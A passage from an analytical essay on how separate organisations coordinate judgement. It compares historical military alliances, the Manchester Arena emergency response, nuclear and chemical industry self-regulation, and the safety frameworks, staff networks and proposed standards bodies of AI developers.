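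Wellington and Blücher had agreed to support each other, and each kept an officer at the other's headquarters. Karl von Müffling represented the Prussians with Wellington, and Henry Hardinge represented Wellington with Blücher. Wellington told Blücher that he would help him at Ligny if the French didn't attack his own army too. On 16 June Napoleon attacked the Prussians at Ligny, but the French also attacked Wellington at Quatre Bras, and no help arrived. The Prussians lost, and Gneisenau, who already distrusted Wellington, had good reason to retreat east towards his supplies. He went north to Wavre instead, which kept the two armies within reach of each other.

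Wellington then told Blücher that he would fight near Waterloo if at least one Prussian corps joined him. Blücher promised more than one. Gneisenau was still suspicious, and on the morning of 18 June he sent to ask Müffling whether Wellington really meant to fight. The first Prussians went into action late that afternoon. Towards evening another corps, under Hans von Zieten, was about to join Wellington's tired left wing when it turned away to help Prussian troops elsewhere. Müffling rode after Zieten and persuaded him to come back.

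The promise worked partly because both commanders had a strong interest in keeping it, since Napoleon had a good chance of beating either army alone. But the two admirals at Leyte also had a strong interest in protecting the landing, and they still misunderstood each other.

### The four cases compared

| | Shared training | Incentives | Communication | Power of home authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
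| Leyte Gulf | Same academy, war college and doctrine | Same enemy, but orders with different priorities | Slow and indirect | Set the orders, but took little part that night |
| Piracy patrols | Close between NATO and EU navies, looser with China and Russia | Everyone wanted safe shipping | Regular meetings and a shared chat system | Decided what to do with prisoners |
| Afghanistan | Common NATO standards and exercises | Shared mission, but unequal political costs | One headquarters | Could forbid whole types of operation |
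| June 1815 | Little | Each army needed the other | A promise, letters and liaison officers | Far away, so commanders decided |

Wellington and Blücher coordinated better in 1815 than Halsey and Kinkaid did at Leyte, although Halsey and Kinkaid had much more training in common. The comparison suggests that forces with a common interest can manage without shared training if they stay in touch, and that shared training is a poor substitute for staying in touch. Better communication couldn't have solved the main problem in Afghanistan, because the contingents often knew exactly what their allies wanted but weren't allowed to do it.

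Four cases are too few to settle the question, particularly when historians remember two of them for their dramatic endings. The tasks also differed greatly. Wellington needed Blücher to march to a known place, which is easier to promise in advance than a judgement about a doubtful report. Shared training may also have helped in ways that left little trace. For example, American sailors from the two fleets could read each other's signals without an interpreter, which Müffling and Wellington couldn't take for granted.

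Training may also affect whether people think to check what others intend. Gneisenau distrusted Wellington and had someone ask what he intended to do. Kinkaid had served under Halsey and went most of the night without asking about his plans.

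## Emergency services, nuclear operators and chemical firms

Police, fire and ambulance commanders at the same disaster work for separate employers and cannot give one another orders. Britain has tried to make up for this with a common doctrine, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles, or JESIP. According to IFSEC Global, it came out of recommendations from the inquest into the London bombings of July 2005. The first edition appeared in 2013. The second, JESIP's *Joint Doctrine* (2016), came out ten months before a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena.

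Under the doctrine's five principles, commanders should meet at one place near the scene, communicate in plain language, co-ordinate their priorities, reach a joint understanding of the risk, and share what they know about the situation. They then work through the five steps of a "joint decision model": gather information, assess the risks and agree a working strategy, consider powers and policies, identify options, and act and review the result. They repeat these steps using what they have learned. There is also a standard format for reports, METHANE, whose letters stand for items such as the exact location, the hazards and the number of casualties.

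In Simon's terms, JESIP gives commanders a shared aim (saving lives and reducing harm) and a common way of framing the problem, but it doesn't specify how much danger is too much.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

The bomb exploded at 22:31 on 22 May 2017 in a foyer beside Victoria railway station, as the audience was leaving a concert. It killed 22 people. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, reconstructed the emergency response almost minute by minute.

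The response started well. The fire service's control room had heard from both the police and the ambulance service by 22:37, and at 22:43 two armed officers quickly searched the foyer. But the services were already choosing different places to meet.

| Time | Who chose | Meeting place |
|---|---|---|
| 22:40 | Fire service | Philips Park Fire Station |
| 22:43 | British Transport Police | Fishdock car park |
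| 22:43 | Ambulance service | Manchester Central Fire Station |
| 22:50 | First paramedic at the scene | Hunts Bank, a street beside the arena |

Greater Manchester Police had also suggested the cathedral car park, near the arena, as a meeting place. Andrew Berry, the fire officer on duty to liaise with the other services, rejected it and sent the engines to a station three miles from the scene, according to The Independent's *Mobilising miles from scene 'led to fire crews arriving two hours later'*. So the crew from Manchester Central drove away from the arena while ambulances gathered at the station it had left. JESIP required commanders to meet but did not specify where. Their problem resembled Schelling's, in which strangers must meet in New York without communicating, but the commanders could have telephoned each other. Saunders later asked for national guidance on where commanders should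 go.

At 22:47 Inspector Dale Sexton, who was running the Greater Manchester Police response from its control room, declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to an armed terrorist on the move. People had mistakenly reported gunfire. Under the rules of the time, specialist paramedics could enter a "warm" zone but not a "hot" one, where the attacker might be. Sexton didn't tell the other services he had made the declaration. The fire service found out at 00:15, when a police commander told one of its liaison officers. In the same minute another fire officer asked his own control room whether anyone had declared Operation Plato, and was told no. The ambulance service learned of it at 00:18, an hour and a half after the declaration.

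The fire service had stayed away partly because it too feared a gunman. Lord Kerslake, who reviewed the response for the mayor in 2018, found that the service was "outside the loop", The Independent reported. Yet at 23:15 a police commander at headquarters had told his ambulance counterpart that this was not a shooting. The first fire engine reached the station at 00:36, 57 minutes after the last living casualty had left the foyer. Only three paramedics worked in the foyer. Firefighters had suitable stretchers, but in their absence police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried people out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. Saunders concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos could have been saved.

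### Why the commanders judged the risk differently

Sexton told the inquiry that he had deliberately kept the declaration to himself. He said the rules would have made the foyer a hot zone, and rescuers would have had to leave the injured there until armed police had dealt with any attacker (ITV News, *Arena Inquiry hears police officer did not tell emergency crews terror response*, 2021). A former superintendent who took over one of Sexton's roles that night could think of "no circumstance" that would justify such secrecy (Hello Rayo, *Something went wrong with emergency response to arena attack, inquiry told*). According to The Independent, Saunders rejected Sexton's explanation and found that he was overburdened and had overlooked the task.

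If Saunders's account is right, a good rule failed because Sexton had too much to do. By 22:40 he was filling the tactical and strategic command posts for both the whole police response and its firearms officers. If Sexton's account is right, he hid the facts that would have triggered the doctrine because he expected the other services to follow it exactly and thought people would die as a result. Shared doctrine can give people a reason to withhold information from colleagues because it makes those colleagues predictable.

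The people in the foyer largely agreed. The police commander there thought the foyer was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, though nobody asked for his opinion. Firearms officers and the only paramedic present in the first 44 minutes thought so too. They worked for different organisations, but they were all looking at the same room, which probably explains their agreement better than shared training does.

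The common report format didn't get this knowledge to the people who needed it. The paramedic sent a METHANE message to ambulance control at 22:54, and a British Transport Police sergeant's METHANE message reached his own control room at 22:58. The control rooms had no working shared radio channel, which Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists as one of twelve failures.

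Shortly before 01:00, police, ambulance and fire commanders met at the scene to discuss the zones, with the fire chief on the telephone. Saunders listened to the recording and concluded that they still had "no joint understanding of risk". Under JESIP, commanders who share information are expected to agree on the danger and on whom to send in. Saunders thought the services might differ in how much risk they would accept. He rejected the suggestion that firefighters and paramedics were timid, and found that some commanders would have accepted a danger for themselves that they would not order subordinates into. In the terms of the earlier model, the commanders may have had different decision thresholds as well as different estimates, but they had also spent two hours working from different facts.

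### Training on paper and in practice

All the services were supposed to train their people in JESIP. The JESIP (2018) resource manual has guides for teaching commanders and control-room managers, and forms for umpires to use during exercises. But the training hadn't been thorough enough. Temporary Superintendent Arif Nawaz, the police commander who took charge of tactics that night, admitted to the inquiry that he hadn't known what Operation Plato was. Many of the non-specialists who responded had known little or nothing of the plans. Saunders asked British Transport Police to train all its inspectors to command at the scene of a major incident. He also wanted ordinary ambulance crews and fire control staff to take part in joint exercises.

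Earlier exercises had also exposed problems, and Greater Manchester Police has since admitted that it failed to act on lessons from them that could have reduced the load on the duty officer. No one caught Sexton's omission, because almost all the senior commanders believed, as they told Saunders, that it wasn't their job to check whether subordinates had done what they should. Most people from the other services didn't notice that the firefighters were missing, though a responder who had practised often with fire crews would surely have wondered where they were.

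Saunders suggested abandoning JESIP, which had failed in other incidents too. The witnesses all told him its principles were still the best way to get help to the injured, and he came to agree. The gap between what the services endorsed and what they did resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan describe, so Manchester is weak evidence about what well-practised common training could achieve.

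### Changes since 2017

Some changes since then have added training. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service put all its officers from station manager upwards through JESIP courses between October 2018 and June 2021, and the city's services held eight joint exercises in early 2019. Other changes leave people less to work out for themselves. A radio channel now links the services and their control rooms at all hours, and a fire liaison officer sits with the police duty officer during working hours, according to Professional Security.

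The national rules for terrorist attacks have also changed. The December 2020 edition describes the zones more simply and gives commanders more freedom to send people forward. Saunders thought this clarity hadn't yet reached the people who would have to use the rules. He recommended a presumption that specialist rescuers go in unless there is evidence against it. This would amount to agreeing a threshold in advance, so that the mere possibility of a second bomb would no longer hold them back.

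Saunders also considered giving one commander a formal casting vote, but decided against it. He wanted a working assumption that the police commander's view prevails in an Operation Plato incident unless there is a compelling reason to depart from it. After studying in detail how separate services with a common doctrine had failed to agree, he recommended something closer to a chain of command.

It is hard to tell how much better the services would do now. In March 2026 the Nottingham Inquiry (2026), which is examining the June 2023 killings in the city, heard about another Operation Plato declaration. A witness agreed that the log's METHANE entry didn't record the number of casualties or how badly they were hurt. The entry read "at least five units", possibly a slip for five casualties. One log entry is weak evidence, but thirteen years after the first edition, people were still arguing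 over whether staff had filled in the form.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies built a stronger arrangement after an accident to which shared training had contributed. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. A gauge seemed to show plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and there was no serious damage because the reactor was running at low power.

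Eighteen months later a valve stuck at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a different owner but a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Its operators made the same mistake and took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half the core melted. Operators of these reactors had learned never to let the system fill completely with water, because they could lose control of the pressure if it did. People with other training might also have believed the misleading gauge, but this lesson made it much easier to believe. A presidential commission found that an engineer at the manufacturer had asked for clearer instructions after the first accident, but that none had reached the operators.

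The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, describes its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based largely on interviews with people in the industry. INPO writes standards, circulates reports of mishaps and sends teams to inspect each plant. The teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, stay for about two weeks and grade the plant from 1 to 5. An operator from Ohio may spend that time judging whether a plant in Georgia is run well enough, which teaches both sides what the standard means in practice. The fingerprint examiners and the sentencing judges had no comparable system of peer inspection.

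Each utility still trains its own operators, but the board of INPO's National Academy for Nuclear Training, which dates from 1985, decides whether to accredit the programme. The nuclear Navy was another common influence. INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine, and Rees thinks that the Navy's habits of discipline and attention to detail shaped what the institute expected of civilian plants.

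### Why the utilities complied

The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the main reason. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that one more serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so a careless company endangered the careful ones. By law, if an accident costs more than the owner's insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to a limit that from 1988 was $63 million per reactor. The utilities' mutual insurer also required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

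Embarrassment also mattered. INPO kept its grades from the public, but once a year it gathered the chief executives and told them how their plants compared. A manager who could ignore a fine might find it harder to have his peers know that he ran the worst plant in the country.

None of this was enough at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO criticised the plant's management for years and little changed. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant. Rees therefore treats INPO as a complement to government regulation, and gives little reason to think it would have worked alone.

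The utilities also had less to lose by helping one another than most companies do. In the 1980s they were mostly regional monopolies, so they could share good ideas with plants in other regions without losing customers. A similar body for AI developers would have to persuade direct competitors to help one another.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven a year per reactor to fewer than two by the mid-1990s. INPO doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the NRC tightened its rules after 1979 and companies that specialised in nuclear power later bought many of the plants. The figures also measure practice rather than judgement. Instruments trigger an automatic shutdown at a set limit, so better pump maintenance can reduce the number of shutdowns without changing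 how operators would read a confusing gauge. INPO could measure common judgement by putting crews from different companies through the same ambiguous emergency on a simulator and comparing what they did.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to its guiding principles and to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. On paper, Responsible Care looks much like INPO, with common standards, a common purpose and a reputation that all the companies share.

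Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care made its members cleaner. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted the releases by toxicity, because some chemicals do far more harm per kilogram than others, and compared each plant's total with what was usual for its size and industry. In an invented example, a plant that releases 120 units where 100 would be normal scores 20% above expectation. If its releases fall to 110 while those of similar plants fall to 80, it has cut its pollution, but by less than its peers.

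That is roughly what King and Lenox found. Companies that joined tended to pollute more for their size than those that didn't, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry was getting cleaner, so the association could truthfully advertise its members' progress.

King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of penalties. Members reported on their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for ignoring the codes, so a company could enjoy the better reputation and leave the expense to others. This explanation fits the results, but others are possible. King and Lenox couldn't assign companies to the programme at random, and the members, which were often large and well known, may have faced harder problems than their size and industry would suggest. Rees, who also studied Responsible Care, was more hopeful. His 1997 article described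 meetings where executives had to account for their progress in front of one another, much as nuclear executives did.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) also found, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones outside the programme. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership cut industrial accidents by about two thirds. Perhaps companies took the safety codes more seriously because an explosion makes the news and frightens people living near every plant, while a slow leak seldom does. If so, shared fate may reduce one kind of harm but not another within a single programme.

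### Doctrine with and without checks

All three arrangements had a written doctrine and a purpose that nobody opposed, but they differed in what happened to members who ignored the doctrine. INPO sent experienced outsiders into every plant, and owners lost money and standing if their plants got a bad grade. Responsible Care, in the years that King and Lenox studied, relied on companies to report on themselves. In Manchester, the exercises exposed weaknesses, but nobody made sure that the services corrected them.

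The cases also differed in their financial incentives. A chemical company paid for its own filters but shared the benefit to the industry's reputation with other firms. Rescuers in Manchester had no commercial reason to stay away, and many firefighters were angry and ashamed that they had. Their commanders lacked current information from the foyer, and penalties would not have supplied it. A doctrine can therefore fail even when people badly want to follow it, and in that case the remedy is practice and a working radio channel.

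INPO's record shows that its members adopted common practices, but it seldom shows separate companies deciding the same doubtful case. An exception came in 2001, when inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around the metal tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. If a tube broke loose, cooling water would pour out. Nobody knew how many similar reactors had such cracks, and an owner could find out only by shutting down. In August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect by the end of the year or explain why they shouldn't.

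Most of the plants inspected or agreed to inspect. Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977, asked to wait until its scheduled refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. When workers examined the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed the damage.

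The plants that inspected on time belonged to the same institute and had similarly accredited training, but they also faced a deadline from a regulator that could shut them down, so similar judgement may explain little of their agreement. Davis-Besse's refusal was also more than an honest disagreement over weak evidence, since its owner later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the condition of the lid, and paid $28 million.

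## What safety teams at different AI developers share

AI developers have no institute like INPO to inspect them, so anything their safety teams have in common has to come from the people they hire, the papers they read and the policies their companies publish.

### A research community outside the companies

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argued that people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI form an epistemic community, much like Haas's expert networks. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group, chooses a career with the community's ideas in mind, and goes to work on language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the community's forums,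 where someone at a rival company could be reading the same ones.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls this study an ethnography and uses it to raise a concern about monoculture. Members of a close-knit group tend to rely on trust and reputation, and outsiders may find it hard to challenge their claims, so shared errors could spread. The AI safety community also grew up largely outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that it may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

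Ahmed and colleagues looked where the community gathers, so they couldn't tell how many of a company's safety staff belong to it. They also didn't compare how members and non-members judge the same case. Their findings may also be out of date. Critics had complained that the field's members thought too much alike because of its ties to effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions). According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has since broadened to include work on technical governance and system safety.

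Haas also required the members of an epistemic community to agree on causes and remedies. By that test, the AI safety community may be several communities, because some of its members build the most advanced models and others campaign to stop that work.

### Where the staff trained

The closest thing these teams have to a shared school is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship that pairs new researchers with established ones for about three months. MATS reports 446 fellows over four years and more than 100 mentors, including researchers from rival companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2026 it has been moving to three fellowships a year.

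It is harder to find out how many graduates end up on each company's safety team. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, but that presumably includes jobs at charities, government institutes and start-ups. In a voluntary 2025 survey answered by 123 former fellows, between 50% and 100% of each cohort's respondents were in the category "frontier lab". However, MATS doesn't define the category, and some cohorts had only four or six respondents. Not every graduate at a developer does safety work, either. One respondent to an earlier MATS survey was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the models.

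About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship and about 120 got offers. If the graduates think alike, selection may explain it as much as the teaching does. The teaching also varies, because each fellow works with particular mentors. Orvis's soldiers learned to think like their own leaders. If fellows learn to think like their mentors in the same way, two from the same summer could leave with different ideas about what makes a model dangerous.

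In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field. The interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. This is close to the normative process that DiMaggio and Powell described, in which employers hire from the same pool. But many safety jobs involve building safeguards into a product, which requires knowing the company's systems, so developers tend to fill them with engineers they already employ. Those engineers may never have attended a fellowship or read the forums.

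Nobody seems to have published how many safety staff came by each route. Even if 30% of the staff on each of two teams had been fellows, only 9% of pairs with one member from each team would consist of two fellows (0.3 × 0.3), so most pairs would not share that training. Fellows might still influence their colleagues or hold the most important posts.

### Staff who change employers

Some of the similarity between developers may come from people moving between them. A group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, including, according to Longterm Wiki, Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Jan Leike worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at DeepMind and then OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic the same year and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Jacob Coxon, who resigned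 from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

These are well-known people, so their careers don't show how common such moves are. Movement can also make companies less alike. When Leike left OpenAI, he said publicly that safety had lost out to products. If the most worried people keep leaving one company for another, the two companies' staff will differ more in outlook, even though more of them have worked in the same places. Molitor's study of cardiologists suggests that a lone newcomer will mostly adapt to the new team, but Anthropic's founders arrived as a group and could keep the habits they brought.

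OpenAI and Anthropic also share an outside tester, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Its *Featured Research* lists partnerships with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and with Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Sharing a tester gives the two teams more comparable evidence, which should bring their estimates closer even if they took different courses, but it could also lead both to miss the same problems.

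### The safety frameworks

*Safety frameworks* are the closest thing these teams have to written doctrine. They are developers' published policies linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Most set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own.

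METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for some kind of accountability. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their policies. The table gives the newer versions for those two companies and the versions METR compared for Google DeepMind and xAI.

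| Framework | Dangers covered | How it defines a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | By describing an ability, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "High" if the model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no precedent |
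| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, misalignment | As the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological, loss of control | By working back from catastrophic outcomes |
| xAI | Malicious use, including cyber and weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control | With numerical measures |

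All five developers' lists cover chemical or biological weapons, and most cover cyberattacks and some form of losing control of AI. The lists have grown more alike in at least one respect, since Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes loss of control, which its predecessor left out. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as broader and more rigorous. Only Google DeepMind has a separate category for harmful manipulation.

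Common education is only one possible reason for the similarity. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of how the field treats anti-Blackness, argues that the safety community's concern with catastrophe shaped the frameworks, which companies designed internally rather than through public consultation. That would be DiMaggio and Powell's normative process, but companies could also read and copy one another's frameworks, and METR advised them all. Governments now add pressure too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the early frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

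METR's counts also cover only what the policies contain. Two companies can both promise to test for the same danger and still test differently or ignore a bad result. Meyer and Rowan would expect this kind of similarity between written policies.

### The wording of a threshold

The thresholds for biological weapons look similar, but differences appear when someone has to apply them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its first threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the equivalent threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat. Google DeepMind's first level is help for actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

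These definitions require different measurements. A model that helped a novice produce a dangerous agent but not spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's definition also depends on how much harm would follow, which requires guessing how many people would try.

Developers also measure a model's assistance against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose that novices in a trial complete 10% of the steps with the tools of 2021, 25% with the best AI of 2023, and 40% with a new model. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 15 over the 2023 AI. Two teams that both count 20 points or more as "significant" would then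 disagree about the same trial if they used different baselines.

Even the staff of one company can find a threshold hard to define precisely. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the February 2026 version described as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either the models' capabilities or the researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant capabilities. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows 9 times. At double the rate of progress, effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

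It was also unclear whether the threshold would be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have fallen sharply. In July Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". People at a rival company would not have taken part in those discussions, so they could easily have settled on another meaning even if they had started from the same sentence.

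xAI's numerical thresholds avoid some of this argument, though METR quotes xAI as describing measures that it "may utilize". And choosing what to measure still takes judgement.

### Who decides, and what a rival's release changes

None of these frameworks gives an outside body the final decision. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and release decisions and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review some of its risk reports. These reviewers may publish their criticism but can't block a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

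The frameworks leave these people considerable freedom. In its risk reports, Anthropic weighs a model's risks against its benefits to the world, and two people with the same estimate of the risk could value the benefits differently. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 version because its sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards would work. OpenAI was still applying that framework in August 2026, as its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows.

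Competition has also changed what the companies promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and to pause if it couldn't put those measures in place in time. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) released a new version without that unconditional pledge. It reasoned that if it stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

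Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Instead it makes three conditional promises:

- if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead;
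- if there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary;
- if one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here refers to the threshold for automated research. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

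In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

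Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework based its thresholds on whether AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under that wording, Meta's model could arguably count as less dangerous after a rival's release, even if the model itself had not changed. According to METR's comparison, xAI's framework had conditions for halting a release but, unlike the other four, none for halting development.

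These clauses make it harder to tell why companies agree. If Anthropic and OpenAI each saw the other holding back, both might stay cautious, and if each saw the other release a model with weak safeguards, both could relax. Either way, their decisions would match because each had watched the other, regardless of how their staff were trained. The clauses also depend on judging a rival's safeguards from outside, and Anthropic warns that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

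### The staff letter

In July 2026, staff at several rival companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The published version has 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, signed, as did Leike at Anthropic and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk.

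The signatories warn that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and oversight needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't commit their own companies to anything.

The signatures are good evidence that people at different developers share a concern, but much weaker evidence that they share judgement, because nobody had to say how dangerous a model would have to be before they would hold it back. Commenting in a personal capacity, the signatories also hoped for different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow down the race. Schulman wanted the developers to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic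 thought American support was vital to the liberties of the free world.

The number of signatories also doesn't show how widespread the concern is within safety teams. The signatories chose to sign, they include engineers and executives, and the letter gives no figure for how many colleagues declined. Some may have signed because people they admired had done so. Signing also requires little sacrifice from an employee compared with delaying a product, especially when the request is to the government. The letter describes the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

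Schulman said he also signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The letter could do this where private agreement can't, because each signatory can now see that senior people at rival companies share the worry. Schelling's focal points depend on such knowledge, but the letter doesn't specify a danger or date on which the signatories' decisions might converge.

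### Bodies that could bring practice together

The developers' oldest shared body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members discuss methods for testing models and share information about threats and weaknesses. The forum can help them develop a common vocabulary, but it can't tell a member whether to release a model.

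In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision.

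The companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. As of late September, the companies hadn't said what powers it would have to enforce those standards. The new authority could resemble INPO, which had a regulator and an insurer behind it, or Responsible Care, which had no real penalties in its early years.

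Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to letting a few companies write them.

Six companies signed a separate, voluntary White House accord in September 2026. Officials met representatives of SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set deadlines, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

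The accord would give the companies similar structures on similar dates. But each would still have its own team, auditor and committee, so six companies could meet every deadline and still disagree about the same model. Common auditors or test cases would better show whether they were applying the standards alike.

### Why antitrust law favours separate decisions

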